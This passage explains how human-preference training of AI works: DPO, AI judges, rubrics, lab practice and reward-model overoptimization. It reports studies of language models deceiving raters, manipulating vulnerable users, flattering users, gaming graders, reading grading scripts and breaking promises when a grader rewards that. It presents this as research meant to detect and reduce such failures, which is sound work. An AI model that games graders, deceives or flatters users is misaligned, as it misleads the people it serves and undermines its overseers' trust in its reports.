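Suppose there are only two possible answers, equally likely at first, with rewards of 1 and 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the better answer gets a factor of $e^2 = 7.39$ and the worse one a factor of 1, so their probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12. Always giving the better answer would raise the reward from 0.88 to 1, but it would also raise the penalty from 0.16 to 0.35, so the reward minus the penalty would fall from 0.72 to 0.65. With $\beta = 0.1$, the better answer's factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and that answer becomes almost certain.

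The starting probabilities matter just as much. If the better answer starts at one in a million and all the others have a reward of 0, even $\beta = 0.1$ raises it to only about 2%. The penalty protects the model from bizarre answers with undeserved high scores. It also holds back excellent answers that the reference model would almost never write, because it depends on how far the model moves, not whether the move is an improvement.

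The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward usually comes only at the end of the answer, while the penalty applies at every token. The algorithm therefore has to work out which of several hundred tokens earned the reward. The penalty alone also didn't preserve all of GPT-3's abilities. InstructGPT got worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing ordinary next-token prediction into the third step, without making raters like the answers less.

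### Removing the reward model

The pipeline is awkward to run because it involves several large networks and the model must keep generating new answers during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler method, DPO, that trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

The derivation starts from the formula for the best policy. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

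$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model only uses the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. If people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss for the pair becomes

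$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-d}\big), \qquad d = s(y_w)-s(y_l), \qquad s(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

This contains only the model in training and the reference model. In the example with two answers, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 and $\beta = 0.5$, so the difference $d$ is $0.5\times\ln(0.88/0.12)$, or about 1, which matches the original difference in reward.

DPO training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest changes for pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better on summaries and on single replies in a dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes it as much simpler to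 implement and more stable.

Without a separate reward model, DPO mainly loses feedback on new answers. A reward model can score whatever the language model writes during training, including answers unlike any that people have compared. Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so people have to judge more pairs if the model's behavior changes. In Ziegler's summarization experiment, people preferred the model trained with online feedback 71% of the time, which suggests that feedback on new answers can matter, although both models in that comparison had a reward model. DPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model is also less direct, because it compares the two models only on answers in the dataset, while PPO compares them on the answers the model is currently writing.

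A language model trained with DPO still implies a reward for any answer, which is why the paper's subtitle calls it "secretly a reward model". But the goal and the behavior are now in the same network, so engineers can no longer check a separate reward model to tell which of the two caused a bad answer.

### AI judges, checkable answers and rubrics

DPO still needs people to compare answers. A language model can save them time by doing the comparing instead. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic gave a model a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution, and had it choose the answer that followed them better. They then used those choices to train a reward model to recognize harmless answers. Rafailov and colleagues describe this approach as needing people only to write the text that guides the AI judge. Human feedback still plays an indirect part, since the judge has usually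 been trained on it to follow instructions.

Written principles are easier to inspect than thousands of comparisons, and changing a sentence is cheaper than hiring raters again. But applying a principle such as "be considerate" depends mostly on the judge's interpretation. If that interpretation is wrong, the same error affects every comparison, whereas careless mistakes by many different people partly cancel out.

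Some tasks can be graded without anyone's opinion. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code on test cases. Training on the results of such checks is called reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*. As in games, an algorithm computes the reward, and the weakness is the same, because the check covers only what somebody wrote into it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that developers may also care about style, consistency or length, and that being able to verify correctness doesn't settle how much to reward each of these.

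For tasks without a single right answer, developers increasingly use *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria like those a teacher uses to grade essays. The criteria for a summary of a medical trial might be that it gives the number of patients, mentions the side effects and avoids claiming more than the trial found. A language model checks each criterion, and a program combines the results into one reward. Developers can then see why an answer scored badly. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* points out that the reward depends strongly on the quality of the model that checks the criteria.

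Each task also needs a rubric, and human comparisons can help train a model to write one. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) trains a model to write a rubric from the instruction alone, so it can't tailor the rubric to the preferred answer. A second, fixed model then uses the rubric to score two answers from an existing set of comparisons. The first model gets a reward of 1 if the preferred answer scores higher, and 0 if the answers tie, the other answer scores higher or the rubric is badly formed.

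A rubric could still pick the better answer for the wrong reason, such as its length, if longer answers are usually better. The paper therefore separately measures how faithful the rubrics are to the task. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) also learns rubrics from human preferences, and uses them to train agents that research a question and write a long report on it.

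Other work leaves people out of this stage. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models score an answer using the same rubric, and a smaller judge learns to reproduce their median score for each criterion. Taking the median removes occasional mistakes by a single model, but not mistakes that most of the models share.

### What the laboratories report

Companies that let anyone download their models tend to explain the training in the most detail. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a system that uses nearly all of these signals:

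| Task | Where the reward comes from |
|---|---|
| Logic, code, following instructions | Programs that apply fixed rules |
| Science and mathematics | A model that checks the answer |
| Open-ended answers | A model that compares the answer with a fixed reference answer |
| Searching for information | A language model that checks whether the agent found the right items |
| Research reports | A language model that marks each rubric item as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied |

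Comparisons are used here mainly to train the judge of open-ended answers. It learns from a curated set of preference pairs, with a loss much like that of an ordinary reward model. StepFun also built a length penalty into this judge to stop answers from growing longer during training, a tendency Stiennon and colleagues had to correct for in 2020. Checking science and mathematics answers with a model, instead of a simple program for matching mathematical answers, improved results by 2% on average.

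*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and drops the conventional reward model. For tasks that are hard to verify, the model being trained also acts as the judge. It uses a rubric to reason about each answer before scoring it, and RL improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, says that this works better and needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". Sharing one network lets the judge benefit from what the writer learns. But if the model learns a wrong idea of what makes a good answer, the error can affect both its writing and its grading, and it has to be detected using the few human annotations.

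DeepSeek trains separate specialists in this way, in areas such as mathematics and coding, and then combines more than ten of them into one model. The combined model generates its own text and learns to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist gives to each next token. The loss is again a KL divergence, but now it measures the distance to a teacher the model should imitate. This training replaced a final stage of RL on a mixture of tasks, so any preferences that shaped the specialists reach the final model indirectly, through their predictions.

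The leading American companies reveal less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that training after pretraining aimed to align the model's behavior with the values in Claude's constitution. It also says that paid workers help improve Anthropic's models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and attempts to make the models misbehave, so people still compare answers for the company. Jan Leike's account of how Anthropic stopped its models from blackmailing people mentions data for a reward model, which suggests that Anthropic still trains one. But the card's description of training doesn't give the number of comparisons or explain how Anthropic weighs them against the constitution. *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed.

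OpenAI published the number of prompts and raters behind InstructGPT but is now much less specific. The description of training in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers, which also helps it follow OpenAI's written policies, but doesn't mention human comparisons. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model, OpenAI attributes better alignment partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning" but doesn't say who or what does the grading.

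OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European law requires, reports that OpenAI and its suppliers create training data and that experienced professionals produced examples of real office work. Conversations with ChatGPT and sessions with the coding agent Codex may also be used, depending on users' privacy settings. The summary doesn't mention preference comparisons or reward models, but OpenAI may still use them, because "data to help our models improve" could easily include comparisons. The public record shows that human preferences still play some part in training leading models, but not how much they contribute compared with AI judges and automatic checks.

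### From judging an answer to judging a session

In InstructGPT's RL training, each episode was a single answer. An agent that uses tools can take many steps to finish a task. It might search a company's files, run a program, read the error message, change the code and run it again. DeepSeek allows up to 500 such steps when it tests its model on programming tasks. Each step's result depends on files and programs outside the model, so training needs a working environment, as it did for the robots and Atari games.

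A judge who reads only the final message can miss most of what an agent did. An agent might book the right flight but also send the itinerary to everyone in the user's address book, then truthfully report that it booked the flight. For this reason, OpenAI's safety tests for agents judge the actions as well as the final response. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 of its own Codex tasks in a simulation, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor. These tests were of a finished model, but a reward based only on the final message could miss the same kind of misbehavior during training.

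Sessions also provide evidence that a single answer lacks. If an agent has written a program, the judge can run it to see whether it works instead of guessing from the text. The judge can also check a full record of the agent's commands and their results. DeepSeek collects such records from hundreds of thousands of isolated computing environments running at once. Its judge scores whole sessions, whereas the raters in 2017 watched clips of a second or two.

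Running so many long sessions can itself change what an agent learns. DeepSeek's training jobs share computers with more urgent work, which often interrupts them. If every unfinished answer restarted from the beginning, short answers would be more likely to finish before the next interruption. The training data would then contain too many short answers, and the model would learn to write less even if no judge preferred brevity. DeepSeek therefore saves each token as the model writes it and resumes from the same place. It also keeps the results of earlier commands, so that resuming a session doesn't repeat an action such as deleting a file.

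## What goes wrong when an agent optimizes a learned reward?

Interrupted sessions can bias an agent by accident, but the learned reward is a more persistent source of trouble. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever behavior scores highest, and some behavior scores highly only by mistake. The table robot could collect a high reward and still fail its owner in three ways:

- **The reward model misreads the judge.** The robot throws a cloth over the dirty plates. Any rater would reject this, but the reward model has never seen such a clip and scores it highly.
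- **The judge is mistaken.** The robot pushes the crumbs under the placemats. The rater sees a spotless table in the video and picks that clip, so the reward model learns the rater's opinion correctly.
- **The agent pursues approval.** The robot cleans properly throughout training, but only because it has learned to do whatever the grader rewards. When it believes that nobody is grading, it has no reason to clean.

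More comparisons from the same raters can correct the problem with the cloth but not the one with the crumbs, and they may never reveal that the robot cleans only for the grader.

### When the reward model misreads the judge

The 2017 agents did much worse when all the comparisons came from the start of training. In Pong, Christiano and colleagues found that the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. It kept the ball in play in extremely long volleys, repeating the same sequence of events. A program that knew the true score made the comparisons, so mistaken judgments were not the cause. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. This may be because an untrained Pong player loses most points and wins very few, so early clips show little of what winning looks like.

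Optimizing a learned reward goes wrong because of *distributional shift*, meaning the reward model has to score situations unlike the ones it learned from. Reinforcement learning inherently causes this shift, because the agent's behavior changes as it learns and moves toward whatever the reward model overrates.

A reward model can be unsafe to optimize even after it has learned from a whole training run. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful Atari runs, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents had a finished reward model from the first step, which should have made learning easier, but they did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The published curves for these three games, each from a single run, show the predicted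 reward climbing while the true score collapses.

The frozen reward models had fitted their comparisons well, so a poor fit doesn't explain the collapse. The original agents had trained while the judge was still comparing clips, so if one began to exploit a loophole, clips of the exploit soon appeared in the comparisons and the judge marked them down. The new agents found loopholes that no comparison had covered, and nobody corrected the reward model.

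### How far can an agent push a reward model?

The Atari curves show that true reward can fall, but they don't give a rule for when the fall begins. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, looked for such a rule in language models. They needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized against the smaller models and measured how the gold score changed.

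They optimized with RL and with *best-of-n sampling*, which generates $n$ answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score, without further training. They measured how far each method had moved from the original model by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of about 5.9 and a $d$ of about 2.4.

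In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell, and a simple formula with two constants, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, fitted the curve. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward at distance $d$ | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$ |
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
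| Distance at which all the gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

For example, in RL with the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold reward peaks at a distance of about 4.5, where it is 1.8 above its starting level. It falls back to that level at a distance of 12.2, and beyond that the model is worse than before it was trained on the reward. The smaller reward model's own score keeps rising past the peak, so it doesn't show the decline.

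Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking at values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The RL formula is less reliable near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Random error in the reward model can't explain why the true reward falls instead of just leveling off. Suppose the predicted reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both the true reward and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. Choosing an answer that scores one point higher then gains half a point of true reward on average, so the true reward still rises, but more slowly than the predicted reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to distributional shift. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the comparisons. The reward model then learns to score longer answers higher, and the language model keeps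 adding words long after they have stopped helping. The team had seen this problem in other experiments with the same setup.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so an agent could optimize against them further before the gold reward fell. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times did not raise the gold reward, whereas using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the reward model faster than one with 1.2 billion. Its gold reward started higher and rose less, but peaked at almost the same distance.

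Removing the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that true reward, approximated by GPT-4's preferences, also rises and then falls in DPO-type methods. The RL formula fit these results well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for the curve's exact shape. The effect of data is also less settled than the effect of model size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but never found an explicit law for its effect.

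### Which remedies work against misreading?

Online feedback has the best record against reward hacking. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. With online feedback, the score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially when labels contained errors, but these drops were temporary.

Gao and colleagues estimated how much fresh feedback should help a language model. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances simply add up, each round contributes $\frac{d}{k}\big(\alpha - \beta \ln \frac{d}{k}\big)$, and the total is

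$$d(\alpha - \beta \ln d) + \beta d \ln k.$$

The last term is the gain from the extra rounds. Taken literally, the formula also implies that four rounds allow a peak four times as high, a pattern that can't continue indefinitely as rounds are added. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when the rounds become very short, and they hadn't tested it with real repeated feedback. In the formula, fresh feedback reduces the damage from distributional shift but not the part of the shortfall that comes from random error.

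**Ensembles**, like the three reward models of the 2017 system, can help when only one network is wrong, but the result depends on how the system combines their scores. Suppose the networks score the cloth over the plates at 12, 1 and 2, and actual cleaning at 4, 4 and 4. Averaging ranks the cloth higher, 5 to 4. Taking the lowest score ranks cleaning higher, 4 to 1, though a system that always uses the lowest score will also reject some good ideas. Neither rule helps if all three networks make the same mistake, and they are likely to share many mistakes because they learned from samples of the same answers.

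**Penalties** for moving away from the original model are standard in RLHF. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a model trained with the KL penalty had a higher predicted reward at any given distance from the original than one trained without it, but no more gold reward. The penalty worked like early stopping. This is still useful because it can stop a model before its gold reward starts to fall, but it doesn't raise the peak, and outside an experiment nobody has a gold score to show where the peak is. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend heavily on their training settings. Penalizing one known exploit can also fail to help. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a correction for length didn't reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse.

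**Adversarial examples** come from a deliberate search for behavior that the reward model overrates. Ibarz and colleagues compare online feedback to such a search, done by the agent itself. A separate search could find the cloth exploit before the robot does, which matters if the exploit is dangerous, but it can correct only the exploits it finds. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and that their scaling laws may fail for models that can.

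All four remedies assume that the judge, once shown the exploit, will recognize it as one.

### When the judge is mistaken

The experiments of Gao and colleagues exclude this failure by design because they treat the gold model's preferences as correct. They call this the main limitation of their work, and give an example that OpenAI published alongside the 2017 method. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and human raters judged its performance from video. The hand learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. A reward model that predicted the raters' judgments perfectly would have rewarded this behavior.

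A language model can earn more reward by making its wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people check answers to questions about long texts, and programs written to solve coding problems, with three to ten minutes for each. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people tried. This is more worrying than an experiment that deliberately trains models to deceive, because nobody had trained these models to do so. The time limit clearly matters, but paid raters also work under time limits.

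In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied feedback from users instead of paid raters. They trained language models on the approval of simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive the vulnerable users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognize them and behaved well with everyone else, so a check of average conversations would have found little. Filtering the training data with an AI judge helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. A language model played the users, so the study can't show how many real people would be manipulated, but it does show that RL can find and exploit a small vulnerable minority among the people giving feedback.

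A milder version reached the public on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

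Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to go ahead. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because, like the new reward, it relied on whether users liked the responses. The expert testers who noticed something were judging the model in a different way.

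AI judges can be fooled as well. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation on its own. The auditor gamed both, by manufacturing alarming findings or by announcing conclusions it hadn't established. They then had the judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario, which proved more robust, though the auditor also had to train on harmless models to keep false alarms rare. The comparison helped by changing what the judge saw, whereas more scores of the old kind would have kept rewarding alarming reports.

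### Why more of the same feedback doesn't help

Write $q$ for how good a piece of behavior really is, $j$ for how much the judge approves of it, and $\hat{r}$ for the reward model's prediction. The total error is then

$$\hat{r} - q = (\hat{r} - j) + (j - q).$$

More comparisons shrink the first bracket because they give the reward model more evidence about what the judge approves of. They have no effect on the second bracket, which doesn't contain the reward model.

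Random mistakes by the judge, by contrast, average out. Suppose raters compare a table with crumbs hidden under the placemats to one that is really clean, and each picks the clean table 60% of the time. A majority of 101 raters will almost certainly pick the clean table. But suppose the table with hidden crumbs looks slightly tidier on video, so that each rater picks the clean table only 40% of the time. Then a majority of 11 raters gets it right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2%. In that case, more feedback increases the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer.

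Online feedback can make matters worse. It discourages the robot from using the cloth, because the rater sees the cloth and objects. But when the robot hides crumbs better, the rater sees fewer of them and approves, so each round of new comparisons teaches the robot to hide them better. Meanwhile, the reward model predicts the rater's choices more and more accurately, and anyone who watches only that accuracy will think training is going well.

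Better equipping the rater does help. The rater could get a second camera, more time, permission to lift the placemats, or help from someone who knows where robots hide crumbs. This is easy to arrange for a table, but much harder when the rater has already seen everything and can't understand it or foresee its consequences.

### When the agent pursues the grader's approval

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the judge is right and the reward model agrees with the judge, as in the experiment where an agent rewarded for opening boxes learned to collect keys. A language model that knows how AI training works could learn to find out what its grader rewards and produce that, whether the grader is a reward model, a test or a monitor. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*.

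Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model might skip difficult software tests out of a narrow habit, without any idea of a grader, while a reward-seeker might behave perfectly because good behavior is rewarded. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a model that cares about the task.

The team, from OpenAI and the AI testing organization Apollo Research, therefore made the two disagree. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from four points in one RL run without safety training. They then trained each version further on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals that described what the grader rewards and what somebody else prefers. The first tests used matters of taste in programming, such as single or double quotation marks. One copy of the model read that the grader likes single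 quotes and OpenAI's leadership likes double quotes, and another copy read the reverse. For a feature $f$, with the grader $G$ on one side and the other party $D$ on the other, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G \text{ wants } f,\ D \text{ doesn't}) - \text{rate}_f(D \text{ wants } f,\ G \text{ doesn't}).$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The second party is necessary because in early trials, when the documents described only one party's taste, models tended to assume that everyone else shared it.

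Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favor of the grader grew from the early to the late versions, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others.

Quotation marks are harmless, so the team also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without it. Højmark and colleagues report how often it broke the promise:

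| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the left column, the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, so the late version usually went against what it believed its developer wanted. The 87% is close to how often it broke the promise before reading any documents. Its behavior changed because it believed that honesty is rewarded. A developer who saw only the 9% result would have thought the model was honest.

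To test the measure, the researchers applied it to three models they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks the user-pleasing model leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that model. In two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained to hack rewards, the gap rose from 33 to 86 points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

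The finding may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, and didn't find the effect. Nobody yet knows which differences between the two training runs explain the different results. Neither experiment isolated the effect of a reward model trained on human comparisons. They show what can happen when a capable model trains against a grader, as in RLHF.

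An agent trained to earn approval also has an incentive to get it without doing the task. Højmark and colleagues found that versions of o3 looked for and read the grading script in up to a third of attempts on some tests. Reading the script stops short of reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the grading itself. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* presents four games with loopholes, one of which allowed tampering, and reports that models trained with RL often learned to exploit such loopholes without being told to.

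### Why training might favor reward-seeking

When an agent learns the wrong goal, the usual fix is to train it in more varied environments. An agent that collects keys, for example, will stop if it trains in enough environments where keys are useless. But more variety doesn't correct an agent that seeks reward and correctly guesses what each grader wants, because it does well in every environment.

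Training on a wider variety of tasks might even encourage reward-seeking. Suppose a run has 10,000 attempts split evenly among 10 kinds of task, each with its own useful habit. Each habit can then be reinforced in 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 kinds of task, each can be reinforced in only 10, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 10,000. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model of this idea, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training even if it starts out very rare.

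A toy model can't show that real training works this way. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research try to make such arguments measurable. Their framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL, and they tested it on real training runs.

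Punishing bad behavior whenever it appears isn't a reliable fix either. Højmark and colleagues point out that it may only teach the model what graders punish. For example, changing what the late version of o3 believed about the grader could make it honest, but it would presumably have gone back to breaking promises if those beliefs had changed again. Højmark and colleagues recommend testing for reward-seeking during training, while developers can still see when it appears.

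## Why is feedback on long tasks hard to obtain?

Most of the raters so far could look at a whole answer or a whole clip before judging it. That changes when an agent works for hours or weeks. Suppose the table robot takes over the kitchen for a month and does all the shopping, cooking and cleaning, and its owner then says whether the month went well. Feedback of this kind faces four obstacles:

- Watching a month of kitchen work takes a month, and comparing two of them takes two.
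- Some results show up late. Nobody knows that the robot bought too many potatoes until they sprout.
- "The month went well" is one verdict on thousands of actions, and it doesn't reveal which of them mattered.
- After thirty frozen pizzas, the owner may have come to like frozen pizza, so the person giving the verdict no longer wants what they wanted when the month began.

### What it costs to watch

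In the 2017 experiments, people took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so the 700 comparisons for a simulated robot took 35 to 58 minutes. If each clip were an hour-long episode, watching 700 pairs would take 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks. At the US minimum wage, the cost would rise from a few dollars to about $10,000, and long tasks often need raters who earn much more than the minimum wage. Raters who skimmed the episodes would miss things.

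Christiano and colleagues looked for the clip length that made the best use of a rater's time. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, presumably because neighboring frames show much the same thing. Very short clips saved little time, since raters needed a while to understand the situation. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The team tried to use the shortest clips in that range, which were one or two seconds long. On the simulated robots, single frames worked much worse than clips, and matching the clips' results would have taken many more comparisons.

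A person can tell from one second of video whether a hopping robot is about to fall over, but even an hour of watching an agent write software may not show whether the design was sensible. Longer tasks therefore need longer clips, so the 2017 method saves less human time on them.

### Which action deserves the credit?

Leike and colleagues say one advantage of reward modeling is that it moves the burden of credit assignment from the user to the agent. A person who demonstrates a task or rates every action has to know roughly which actions are good. If the person judges outcomes instead, the RL algorithm has to work that out. For example, a person can see who won a game of Go without knowing which move decided it.

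When feedback comes only at the end of an episode, the agent has to work out which steps helped, and this takes more episodes when the task is longer. Suppose an episode has $T$ steps, and at each step the agent picks at random between an option that adds 1 to the final score and one that subtracts 1. The agent can find out which option is better at a particular step by comparing the average final scores of episodes with each option. The true difference is 2, but the other $T-1$ steps add noise. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the agent needs about $4(T-1)$ episodes, which is 36 for 10 steps and 3,996 for 1,000 steps. The same episodes can be used for every step, but each has to run to the end and be scored. A choice between two episodes would also give the agent less information than the exact scores in this example.

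RL can only pass rewards back to earlier actions correctly if the reward model has assigned the rewards to the right steps, and a comparison gives the model little information about which steps those are. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined a standard reward model on a simulated task in which a robot arm closes a box. The model gave almost the same reward to every step in a segment, while the true reward was clearly higher at some moments than at others. They blame the Bradley-Terry loss, and they are right that nothing in it favors one step over another. They also say the loss stops changing the rewards once the preferred segment has the higher total, though in fact the changes only get smaller.

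Their remedy uses a single expert demonstration. For each step $t$ of a segment, the program measures the distance $d_t$ to the most similar step in the demonstration and gives the step a weight

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(-d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(-d_{t'}/\tau)},$$

where a small $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the steps most like the expert's. The weighted sum of rewards then replaces the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry formula. With 200 comparisons, this raised the success rate at closing the box from 2.0% to 41.2%. The demonstration alone can't explain the gain, because agents that first imitated it and then learned from comparisons stayed at 2.0%. With 200 comparisons from real people, the method reached 56.4%, against 19.2% for the better of two rival methods.

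The weighting is based on the assumption that the steps most like the expert's decided the comparison. That seems reasonable for a robot arm closing a box. But if the kitchen robot drops a stack of plates, the drop is unlike anything the expert did, so it gets a low weight even though it is what the rater objected to.

Another approach is to learn from people's judgments of whole episodes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) have a person give each finished episode one of $K$ possible scores, and the reward can depend on everything that happened in the episode. They prove that the total shortfall compared with the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes would about halve the average shortfall. However, the proof assumes the agent already knows how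 likely each action is to lead to each result, which is realistic in the small grid worlds of their experiments but not in a kitchen. The guarantee is also stated in terms of the number of episodes, and the method doesn't make each episode shorter or easier to judge.

### Why judging early is no cure

A rater who can't wait for the potatoes to sprout could judge the shopping trip right away. But the rating would then depend on the rater's prediction of how the purchase will turn out, which the agent can influence.

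Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, make this precise for a user who consults an AI and then acts on its advice. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation and $s$ the true state of the world. Let $EU(s,z)$ be how well things will turn out on average if a user in state $z$ acts in world $s$. The *foresight value* and the *hindsight value* are

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[EU(s,z)\big].$$

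The foresight and hindsight values both depend on $z$, because what users believe affects what they do. In the foresight value, $s$ comes from the user's own beliefs $b$, which the AI has just helped to form, while in the hindsight value it comes from a model of the world, $P$, that does not depend on what the AI said.

For example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. Liang and colleagues score buying nothing as 0, buying a television without 8K as −1, and buying the cheapest one with 8K as 1. If the assistant is honest, the customer buys nothing, so the expected and actual scores are both 0. If the assistant claims that the cheapest television has 8K, the customer expects 1 but gets −1. Feedback collected at the end of the conversation reflects the expected score, so it favors the lie.

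Liang and colleagues trained small language models as advisers for shopping, restaurants and online courses, with a larger language model playing the customer. When the customer gave feedback right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the advice fell. In the shopping task, the value ended up below zero, so customers would have been better off buying nothing. The team then simulated the customer's decision and its outcome before asking for feedback, a method they call *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS). With this method, satisfaction and real value both rose.

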